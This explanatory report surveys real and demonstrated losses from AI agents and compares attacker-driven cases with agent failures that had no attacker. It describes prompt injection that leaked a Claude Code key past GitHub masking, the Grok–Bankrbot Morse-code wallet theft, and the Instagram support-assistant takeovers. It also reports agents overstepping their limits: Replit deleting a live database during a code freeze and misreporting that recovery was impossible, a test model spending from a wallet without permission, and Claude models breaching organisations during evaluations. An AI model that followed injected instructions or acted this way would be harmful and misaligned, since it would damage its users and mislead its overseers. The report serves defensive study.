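Cline's issue-handling job used the Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's software for running Claude Code in GitHub jobs. Microsoft's research on the action (listed in ATLAS as CS0067) demonstrates the kind of theft that probably happened at Cline.

Anthropic had anticipated that an attacker might get the agent to reveal secrets, so the software ran the agent's commands in a sealed-off environment from which it had removed credentials. But the agent's separate tool for reading files ran outside that environment. Microsoft's researchers planted instructions in GitHub content that made the agent use this tool to get the job's Anthropic key.

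They still had to get the key out. The model might refuse to print an obvious key, and GitHub blanks out keys it recognises. So the planted text presented the task as a compliance review and had the agent print the key in a slightly altered form, which got past both safeguards.

A thief with such a key could use Claude at the owner's expense, and Microsoft notes that the same method might reach other credentials on the runner. But the researchers did this in a lab test, using their own job. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* covers another flaw in the same software, which could have let an attacker change the code of any vulnerable project. Anthropic fixed that flaw within four days.

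The Cline incident makes these demonstrations more worrying because it showed that a build system's credentials can be stolen through an agent outside the laboratory. An analyst would still list them as demonstrations.

The rule Microsoft recommends for agents in build systems broadens Willison's warning about the "lethal trifecta". It covers access to sensitive systems as well as to private data, and the ability to change things as well as to send data out. The rule would have prohibited Cline's job, but only if somebody had realised that access to a shared cache counts as access to a sensitive system.

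| Case | Route in | What the victim's agent did | What was lost | Who confirmed it | Later loss through stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A GitHub token with excessive permissions | Nothing, because the call to it failed | Nothing by customers; AWS had to repair its code | AWS | None reported |
| Nx, August 2025 | A flaw in a GitHub job, then a stolen npm token | Searched for files, with some success in under a quarter of cases | Secrets of more than 1,700 users | Wiz | Over 6,700 private repositories made public; at one company, files stolen and production systems destroyed, according to Google |
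| Cline, February 2026 | Probably prompt injection through an issue | Probably ran the attacker's code | A publishing token | Cline, except for the injection | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Ordinary flaws in GitHub jobs | Resisted at ambient-code; possibly helped the attacker elsewhere | Access tokens at Trivy and awesome-go | InfoQ and Robert, citing the security company StepSecurity | Trivy's releases deleted and a malicious extension published |
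| Claude Code GitHub Action, 2026 | Prompt injection in a lab | Printed a key | Nothing | Microsoft | None |

In the four real attacks, the most serious harm came from what someone did, or could have done, with a credential. A perfect filter for injected instructions would probably have prevented the Cline theft but none of the other documented losses. Tighter control of tokens would have helped more often. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the outsider from changing Amazon Q's code, and narrower permissions on the link between GitHub and AWS might have stopped UNC6426 before it could delete anything.

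Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so a thief can no longer steal one and use it weeks later. That change alone wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the release job from publishing while it runs, so Cline also no longer lets jobs that hold publishing credentials use the shared cache.

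## Have attackers used agents to destroy data, stop services or take money?

Attackers have taken money from agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. In the clearest case, in May 2026, somebody got one AI system to relay an order to another, which transferred tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The same month, Meta discovered that outsiders had used its AI support assistant to take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts. There is much less evidence that attackers have used agents to destroy data. Researchers have made an agent wipe a computer, but no case study in ATLAS describes an attacker doing this to a real victim. Most documented service interruptions happened because an operator switched off a compromised product.

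### Destruction

In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer tested Claude's computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a computer. The researchers hid instructions in a PDF and disguised them to get past the model's safeguards. When a user asked the agent to work with the PDF, it ran a command to delete the computer's entire file system. MITRE lists the test as an exercise (CS0046).

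The nearest real case in ATLAS is Amazon Q, where an outsider's instructions to delete files reached customers but never ran. The collection by Wang and colleagues includes 72 incidents with real-world harm. Of these, 32 involved lost data and ten had an attacker, so at most ten of the data losses were attacks, which gives a rough upper limit for cases outside ATLAS. The deletions they describe in detail, such as Replit's, were not attacks. Prompt injection accounts for two of the 72 incidents.

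Someone who wants to destroy a company's data has more dependable methods than instructing its agent, which may refuse. UNC6426, for example, used credentials stolen through the Nx attack. How often an agent refuses depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 43 incidents in which an agent had followed instructions from an untrusted source, and ran five newer models on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of its 138 sessions, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 28%. The rebuilt incidents include harms other than deletion, but they suggest that a 2024 test of one model is a poor guide to how a company's agent will behave today.

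These catalogues contain no documented case, but an attack could have happened without being recorded in them. The owner of a wiped database would probably notice the loss, but might blame it on a mistake by the agent rather than on an attacker.

### Physical effects

Researchers at the security company SafeBreach showed in August 2025 that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home (CS0063). The attacker puts instructions in the invitation's title. Gemini reads the title when the user asks about upcoming events, then follows the instructions when the user sends another message, even a simple "Thanks". In the tests, Gemini operated windows, a boiler and lights, deleted calendar events, and started a Zoom call that streamed video from the user's device.

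The delay until the next message matters because it can get around a restriction on tool use. In an earlier exercise, CS0038, a researcher found that Gemini couldn't use sensitive tools in the same turn as it read outside content, but could be instructed to use them a turn later.

ATLAS has no record of an attacker doing any of this outside a test. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 44 records of physical machines that act autonomously without generative AI, and 43 of them involved actual harm. But most of the registry's records outside software agents concern failures of perception and planning, so they don't show that anyone has caused physical harm by hijacking an assistant. A company would face this hazard only if it connected an assistant to physical systems such as heating or door locks.

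### Interruption

The brief MathGPT outage is the clearest demonstration of a service interruption. Real compromises have caused longer outages, mostly because operators shut the services down. Salesloft's Drift, for example, was offline for eleven days.

Meta disabled its account recovery tool after the Instagram takeovers and cancelled every password reset link the tool had generated, according to TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit* (2026). This stopped the attackers, but legitimate users who needed to recover an account presumably had to find another way. Bankr, which runs a cryptocurrency trading agent, temporarily disabled its operations after a theft in May 2026, according to AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026). Among the attackers, only UNC6426 shut down its victim's servers itself,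 and it did not use an agent to do so.

Almost any confirmed compromise can interrupt service, because a careful operator will turn the agent off while investigating. An analyst who looks only for attacks meant to crash an agent will therefore miss the more common kind of interruption. Drift is the only one of these products with published start and end dates for its interruption, so there is too little data to estimate a typical length. The furniture wholesaler could get a more useful estimate by asking how its sales staff would manage for two weeks without their assistant.

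### Thefts from wallet agents

Some agents can use a cryptocurrency wallet's keys to authorise transfers themselves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that handle money, notes that a successful injection can trigger a payment nobody can reverse. Attackers can also profit indirectly from trades they get an agent to make. The attacker's instructions may arrive in a news article, a social media post or the name of a token.

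In the most worrying demonstration, from *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), an attacker plants a false memory in a cryptocurrency agent by messaging it on the chat service Discord. The agent shares its memory across platforms, so the false entry can later affect what it does elsewhere, including where it sends money. Defences in the agent's prompt failed to stop practical versions of the attack, but training the model further looked more promising. Outside cryptocurrency, the Copilot bank-details test in ATLAS shows how an assistant might misdirect an ordinary supplier payment.

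The documented thefts were simpler than the memory attack.

#### Grok and Bankrbot

Grok is the AI that answers users on X, and Bankrbot is Bankr's agent, which carries out transactions that people request in posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* pieces together the theft of 4 May 2026 from posts on X:

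1. Grok's wallet received or already held a Bankr membership token, which apparently gave the wallet wider powers to transfer funds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* has the attacker sending the token.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code for Grok to translate.
3. Grok replied publicly with the plain text, which was an order addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

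CryptoSlate couldn't check the original post, which had disappeared, so the details of the second step are uncertain. But the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain.

Neither system obviously malfunctioned. Grok translated a message, and Bankrbot carried out a command from an account authorized to give it. The incident illustrates Leveson's argument that losses can occur even when each component works as designed. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger one.

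The theft depended on Grok's reply, so it meets the narrow test for attributing a loss to AI. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, also classifies the harm as realized. A Bankr developer said 80% of the funds came back, which leaves $30,000 to $40,000 missing at that day's prices. It is harder to say who bore the loss, because Bankr had automatically created the wallet for an AI-run account.

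Wang and colleagues also recreated this theft. None of their five main models made the same mistake, although the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make it. That conclusion is too strong for this case because they did not test Grok, which had made the mistake in a live product only months earlier.

#### AIXBT

AIXBT, which its makers present as an AI agent, posts market commentary on X. On 18 March 2025 it sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, to an attacker, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The operator said the attacker had got into a dashboard used to control the agent and queued two messages. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team then paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

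The AIXBT account gave a different explanation, posting that it "got baited" into sending the money. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the operator denied anyone had tricked the agent. The operator has an interest in protecting its product, but is still the better source because the account's posts gave conflicting figures for the loss. If the operator is right, the attacker gave orders through the operator's own channel and the agent had little basis for rejecting them, so a filter for untrusted web pages or posts wouldn't have helped.

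#### Fourteen Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the Grok theft, Bankr said an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. AMBCrypto puts the losses at $150,000. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) gives $440,000, but that is the total held in three wallets linked to the attacker, which could include money from other sources.

The cause is uncertain. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thinks the attacker again used the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. If so, the attacker got past the block that Bankr had just strengthened. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) says Bankr told users to create new wallet keys on clean devices and to scan their devices for malware. That advice would suit an ordinary theft of keys equally well.

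| Theft | Reported loss | What the attacker used | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $106,000 | The operator's dashboard | Unknown |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 4 May 2026 | $150,000 to $200,000 | One model's public reply, which another agent obeyed | 80% returned |
| Bankr wallets, 19 May 2026 | About $150,000 | Disputed | Bankr promised to reimburse users |

None of these explanations involves a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves funds on a blockchain. BeInCrypto puts cryptocurrency thefts in 2026 at more than $800 million by May, so the two Bankr cases made up less than 0.1% of the total, even with the higher estimate.

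#### Would better models have prevented the thefts?

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) includes a small test of how two newer Claude models handle such attacks. Each model did ten tasks with a test wallet, and six of the tasks contained a malicious instruction, for example in a fake invoice. In eight of the 12 runs with an attack, the model ignored the instruction or declined the request. Both models proposed paying into a fake bridge (bridges move funds between blockchains). The smaller model, Claude Haiku, also reported trying to follow two other malicious instructions, but a safety filter blocked the attempts. The models had information showing that the blockchain was a test one, which may have made them more cautious.

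The payment to the fake bridge failed because the recipient wasn't on an approved list. When the researchers had another language model judge an equivalent payment, that model approved it. CryptoSlate recommends similar limits outside the model, including approved recipients and spending caps. A list of approved recipients would have stopped Bankrbot's transfer regardless of what Grok replied.

#### Losses that don't quite fit

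A user lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after asking ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) reports that the script sent the wallet's private key to a scam site, and the wallet was empty within 30 minutes. The user ran the code themselves, and the theft doesn't by itself show that anyone had manipulated ChatGPT. Kumar and colleagues have a separate category for cases in which a person acts on an AI's output, with 36 records, 31 of which involve realized harm.

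Some headlines, such as *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), suggest a more serious theft than took place. That article covers an OpenAI research model that used a wallet without permission while testing an app in June 2026. No attacker directed the model, and the tokens it spent came from a test network and had little real-world value.

### Account takeovers through customer service

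In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. Drawing on a video that hackers circulated, Krebs on Security (2026) describes how they abused the assistant. The attacker connected from an internet address near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

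The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the company's filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026). The compromised accounts included those of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, which hackers defaced with pro-Iranian images. An attacker who took over an account could read its private messages and contact details and get into linked accounts, according to This Week in Security. TechNadu reports that Meta couldn't confirm exactly what data the attackers had accessed.

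Press reports give different numbers of victims. Meta's filing lists 20,225 people, a figure that The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* presents as both a minimum and a maximum. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, refers to accounts that the attackers had "potentially" compromised. It therefore seems safest to treat 20,225 as the upper limit of what Meta had identified by June, and the number of completed takeovers may be lower.

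The financial value of the accounts is even less certain. The hackers claimed that the short account names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that some of the hackers advertised stolen names for sale, but asking prices don't measure what the owners lost.

#### Was the assistant tricked?

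Meta's lawyer wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" (Devitt, 2026, *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*). Meta blames a bug in separate code that was supposed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, instead compares AI support bots to human staff, whom a caller can talk into giving away access.

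The hackers' video fits Meta's explanation better, because the attacker just asked and didn't need to persuade the assistant. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would also have let the attacker take over the accounts. The case therefore meets the broad test but probably not the narrow one.

The dispute over whether the fault was in the model or the code matters less for a list of hazards, because in both cases the support agent gives account access to someone who hasn't proved ownership. A check outside the model would prevent this either way, and Meta said it would fix that check before bringing the tool back. Account owners could also protect themselves with multi-factor login, since the hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it.

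It is harder to tell from incident catalogues how often fraudsters talk customer-service agents into giving them refunds or other payments. Wang and colleagues considered rebuilding 199 incidents, including demonstrations, and only five involve customer-facing agents, which is too few to estimate a rate.

### Charges on stolen AI accounts

A thief who gets into a company's account with an AI provider can use the models at the company's expense. Sysdig's 2024 worst-case estimate in CS0030 was $46,000 a day for a single model from the Claude 2 family. Models and prices have both changed since then.

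A company can better estimate this loss from its own spending limit and the time it would take to notice the charges. If the wholesaler capped its AI account at $500 a day and checked only the monthly invoice, a thief could cost it about $15,000. This loss belongs in a separate entry from losses through compromised agents, because a company can suffer it without having any agents.

### Response and legal costs

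Bankr's promise to repay its users is the only response cost in the wallet and Instagram cases that has a figure. Repaying them would cost Bankr about $150,000, if AMBCrypto's estimate is right. An analyst should record this as the users' loss moving to Bankr and not count it twice.

Meta had to notify users and regulators, secure the accounts and review similar recovery systems across its platforms. According to the Maine filing, it didn't offer identity theft protection, a common expense after a breach. Public notices are a poor source for costs because companies filling in a form like Maine's report how many people a breach affected, not how much they spent on it. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few of their sources covered them.

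Legal costs take longer to appear. Microsoft took civil action over Storm-2139, the group that sold access to stolen AI accounts, but MITRE gives no amount for costs or damages. Meta's notices and the news coverage of them date mostly from June 2026, within weeks of the discovery. That is too early for most fines, settlements or insurance payments, so these sources can't support any estimate of those costs, including zero. An analyst who needs a figure could start with the legal costs of ordinary data breaches of a similar size, because the legal consequences probably depend more on whose data leaked than on whether an AI product leaked it.

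## How do these losses compare with those agents cause unprovoked?

In most documented cases where an AI agent destroyed data, no attacker was involved. These failures tend to harm only whoever runs the agent, and in the two best-known cases the owner recovered the data. Attackers have harmed many more organisations, mainly by stealing data and credentials, and restoring a backup does not undo the exposure of confidential data such as a customer list.

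### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent nine days building an app by describing it to Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. It did so during a freeze on code changes that Lemkin had reinforced with eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit used the same database for development and the live site, which SaaStr hadn't expected. The agent ran destructive commands on it after some queries came back empty.

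The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked, while Fortune (2025) describes a manual recovery. On either account, SaaStr recovered its records but lost working time. It might have lost the records too if Lemkin had believed the agent.

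Replit has since separated the development and live databases. According to its documentation, the agent can no longer modify the live one directly. But when a user publishes an app, Replit updates the live database with the agent's structural changes to the development database, including deleted tables and columns. A user who publishes without checking these changes could presumably still lose data.

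### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with courses on working with data. In February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The work relied on Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file". Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives this sequence:

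1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.
2. Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform.
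4. The agent announced that it would finish the job with Terraform's destroy command. This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

The command removed the platform's database, network, servers and automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The lasting cost was a support plan that adds about 10% to Grigorev's cloud bill.

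*AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Grigorev lost the data, but its AI-generated summary doesn't mention the recovery. An analyst who relied on that summary would record a permanent loss.

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev also blames untested backups and the decision to let an agent run Terraform. The agent had advised against managing the new site together with the course platform, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

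### How ROGUE-AI tested the reports

Reports like these name a cause, but usually nobody has tested whether it would produce the harm. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI to test this and published their results in November 2026.

AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. Another agent checked each one against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a victim's account. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two described an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. The error rate of about 30% is a good reason to check details before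 taking them from a catalogue.

In 199 of the 244 confirmed incidents, an action the agent chose had caused the harm and the researchers could recreate the incident without training a model. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of these in 108 simulations, which they call replications. Their selection rule favoured incidents with detailed sources and covered all 38 combinations of setting and cause in the pool.

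Nearly every replication has a control that removes only the cause blamed for the incident. In the Replit replication, the agent has to fix a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes the 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. An ordinary program checks whether the records are still there, because agents often misreport what they have done. Agents wiped the records in about half the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

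This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, because SaaStr's account doesn't mention a test suite. In that account, the agent ran destructive commands after seeing empty results.

Across all the replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs. The rate in the controls was at most 1%, so the blamed causes mattered. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set.

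Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of 108 replications, or 89%. This is the share of reported failures that they could get some model to repeat, not the chance that a company's agent will fail. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108, or 53%. In another 23, only older or weaker models did. The remaining 16 of the 96 needed further changes, such as more turns for the agent or a product detail that the original report had left out.

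Wang and colleagues never reproduced 12 of the incidents, including EchoLeak and one version of the Terraform deletion. They attribute most of these failed reproductions to missing context, since reports rarely include the conversation that led to the harmful command.

Their simulations may also exaggerate the risk of finished products. They ran ten of the destructive replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions, always in the same replication, where the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. In the Replit replication both products stopped to ask for permission.

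### What 62 out of 72 supports

The study's best-known figure comes from sorting the 199 eligible incidents by type of evidence and doesn't depend on the replications. Researchers had demonstrated 89 on real products, 28 came from developers' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The other 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker.

The demonstrations and the incidents with real harm differ widely in cause and outcome. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations, most of which disclosed data, but for only two of the 72 incidents with real harm. The most common outcome in those 72 incidents was lost data, and the most common causes were agents acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic step without a check (21).

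The labels are fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues had another model reclassify the 72 incidents, and it agreed with the original labels on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. Even if all six disagreements were missed attackers, 56 of the 72 incidents (78%) would still have none.

The preference for detailed sources affected which incidents were rebuilt, but it can't have produced this result, because the 72 incidents come from the whole eligible pool. The definition of an incident matters more. An event counts only if an agent acted through a tool and that action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. This is close to the narrow test for attributing a loss to AI, and it excludes Salesloft Drift and Vercel, where thieves used stolen tokens directly. Adding those two would barely change the share, to 62 of 74. Counting victims instead of incidents could reverse the result, because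 the Drift theft alone may have hit hundreds of companies, while failures like Grigorev's have one victim.

The count also depends on which losses people notice and report. Grigorev knew within the hour that the platform was down, and wrote about it. A company whose assistant leaked a file to a competitor might never find out, and plenty of companies must have quietly restored a database that their own agent deleted. Nobody knows which kind of loss goes unrecorded more often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents people like to write about. A catalogue with different rules, such as Kumar and colleagues' registry, can give a different balance.

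The count also doesn't measure how dangerous an attack is once it reaches an agent. Companies use their agents for everyday work, and most of those agents may seldom encounter an attacker. The replications are more informative here because every run contains the hazard. The table gives the share of runs in which each model caused harm.

| Model | No attacker | Any attacker | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection | Malicious or altered components |
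|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise their finding that all five models did more harm without an attacker than when they met untrusted instructions, though for DeepSeek the gap is one percentage point. But when all types of attack are included, three of the five did more harm with an attacker, because attacks using add-ons and connectors that were malicious from the start, or that changed after approval, succeeded so often. One replication resembles the fake Postmark connector and uses a mail server that secretly adds a recipient. GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all 30 repeated sessions. An agent that has no way of seeing the extra recipient could hardly avoid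 this, so the result mostly reflects the server's design rather than the model's behaviour.

The balance may also be shifting toward incidents without an attacker. The pool has 13 of these for all of 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Companies gave agents more work over that period, and journalists probably paid more attention to the failures, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more error-prone.

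Some events look like attacks to the victim even though no attacker directed the agent. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face reported an intrusion to the police, and OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had caused it during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models getting into three other organisations' systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed. In the most serious case, Claude reached credentials and several hundred rows of production data, according to The Record. By 6 December the European Commission was preparing formal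 investigations of both developers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The same hazard with and without an attacker

An AI agent used by DataTalks.Club's owner deleted its database. After the Nx attack, the attacker UNC6426 destroyed another company's databases. Both organizations were already at risk because a command could delete live data without anyone properly checking it first. The malicious code in Amazon Q would have combined the two routes by having the customer's own agent follow an outsider's instructions using the customer's credentials.

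Other hazards on a company's list can also lead to a loss either way:

| Hazard | Loss without an attacker | Loss with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An unchecked command can delete live data | Replit and DataTalks.Club, both restored | Production databases at one company, destroyed by UNC6426 |
| An agent can send large sums without approval | About $441,000 in cryptocurrency sent to a stranger | $150,000 to $200,000 from Grok's wallet, 80% of it returned |
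| Internal material can be made public from an employee's account | Internal screenshots in public code repositories | Over 6,700 private repositories exposed after the Nx attack |

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent $441,000 instead of a small tip, a larger loss than any documented theft from a wallet agent. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistake to a token amount in the wrong unit. The value is uncertain, since they cite a CoinDesk headline that gives it as $250,000. A cap on transfers would have limited both this loss and the theft from Grok's wallet.

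The screenshots and the repositories in the third row aren't comparable in size. Coding agents had uploaded the screenshots under employees' accounts during ordinary work. The mechanism is the same, though, because in both cases one account could read internal material and publish it.

### Which safeguards help

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use. This helps against both mistakes and injected instructions, and a thief who breaks into the agent's machine won't find the credentials there. It would have protected the course platform, whose infrastructure Grigorev's agent didn't need to touch.

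The study also tested limits on what an agent's tools can do, such as lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials and spending caps. With these limits in place, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (4%). The researchers then changed the form of the harmful action to get around each check, and harm rose to 98 of 352 sessions (28%). One check blocked web pages that the site's owner had listed as off limits, but when the researchers moved the data to an unlisted page, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. These simple checks probably protect better against accidents than against an attacker who knows about them.

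Asking the user to confirm risky actions eliminated harm in all 135 sessions, but the simulated user was close to ideal, approving only what the task called for. Grigorev read the agent's plan to run the destroy command and let it go ahead. A confirmation prompt would have helped only if it had listed what the command would delete, or if Grigorev had checked. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than with no defence (94 of 234, or 40%), but the other four models finished a larger share with it.

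Some safeguards mainly help against attackers. Data-flow tracking, which follows where information came from and limits where it can go, also eliminated harm in the original tests, and allowed harm in only three of 62 sessions designed to get around the tracking. It presumably does little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong database.

Another test involved a connector tool that changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description. A fingerprint of the description would probably have missed the change to the fake Postmark connector, because its publisher added a line to the code and had no need to change the description.

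Filters for injected instructions are no help against a no-attacker failure, because there is no injected instruction to find. What did help was a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would drop the production database. Wang and colleagues tried this mostly on replications without an attacker, choosing the ones each model had failed most often:

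| Change | Share of sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| User's rule repeated in the request | 67% to 80% |
| Note that names the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| Note that names the hazard and its consequence | 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

Repeating a rule had only a weak effect, which fits Lemkin's experience with the eleven warnings. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard but never mentioned the hazard before acting.

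Somebody has to know about a hazard before they can write a warning about it, and a company that knew its tests wiped the live database would do better to fix the tests. Warnings make more sense for commands that have to remain dangerous, such as Terraform's destroy command, and a program could automatically list the systems they would affect.

Backups limit the damage no matter who causes it, as long as the same command or stolen credentials can't delete them too. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, and restores the latest backup every night to check that it works. Grigorev also turned on AWS's deletion protection, but notes that anyone can still remove it deliberately from the command line. That protection would probably have stopped Claude Code that night, but an intruder with administrator rights, as UNC6426 had, could have switched it off.

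## What do the incident counts leave out?

A loss enters an incident count only if somebody notices it, connects it with an agent and makes it public. Many losses are probably left out because at least one of these steps doesn't happen. The counts also include hundreds of events that harmed nobody. In the main analysis of Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry, 24% of records involve realized harm, but that share mostly reflects how much security researchers publish. Surveys of companies give figures as high as 65%, with little explanation of what counted as an incident.

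### How an event gets into the registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, security companies' reports, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, and merging duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a source the team could open and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They excluded another 52 leads that had no such source. A quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, and 30 of the records rely on second-hand reports.

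The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. This rules out deepfakes, biased eligibility decisions and most cases where a chatbot only produced forbidden text. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. The team's employer sells agent security products, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest.

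The registry's most useful feature is that it records how an event came to light separately from whether a real party suffered a consequence:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

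One of the three harmful demonstrations appears to be CS0022 in ATLAS, the empty software package. Some companies used the package in their own code, but it did nothing to them, so an incident recorded as realized harm can be very mild.

Kumar and colleagues list the consequences of each event but publish no totals by type, so their paper can't show whether agents leak data more often than they delete it. The sources reported too little about financial losses, or about whether the damage could be reversed, to analyse either. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources also don't establish whether a safeguard worked.

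### What the 24% measures

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. But 242 of the 336 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and they account for only three of the 81. Among the other 94 records, 83% involved realized harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the 24% would fall to 19%, even though no agent had become safer.

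A few publishers strongly affect the share of records that involve realized harm, which is 24% overall. The research site embracethered.com is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). Neither figure is a better estimate of risk than 24%. The registry's public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, warns anyone ranking vendors that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

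To estimate the chance that its email assistant will leak a file this year, the furniture wholesaler would need to know how many companies run similar assistants and how many of them had a leak. The registry lists only some of the leaks and doesn't include the number of companies running these assistants.

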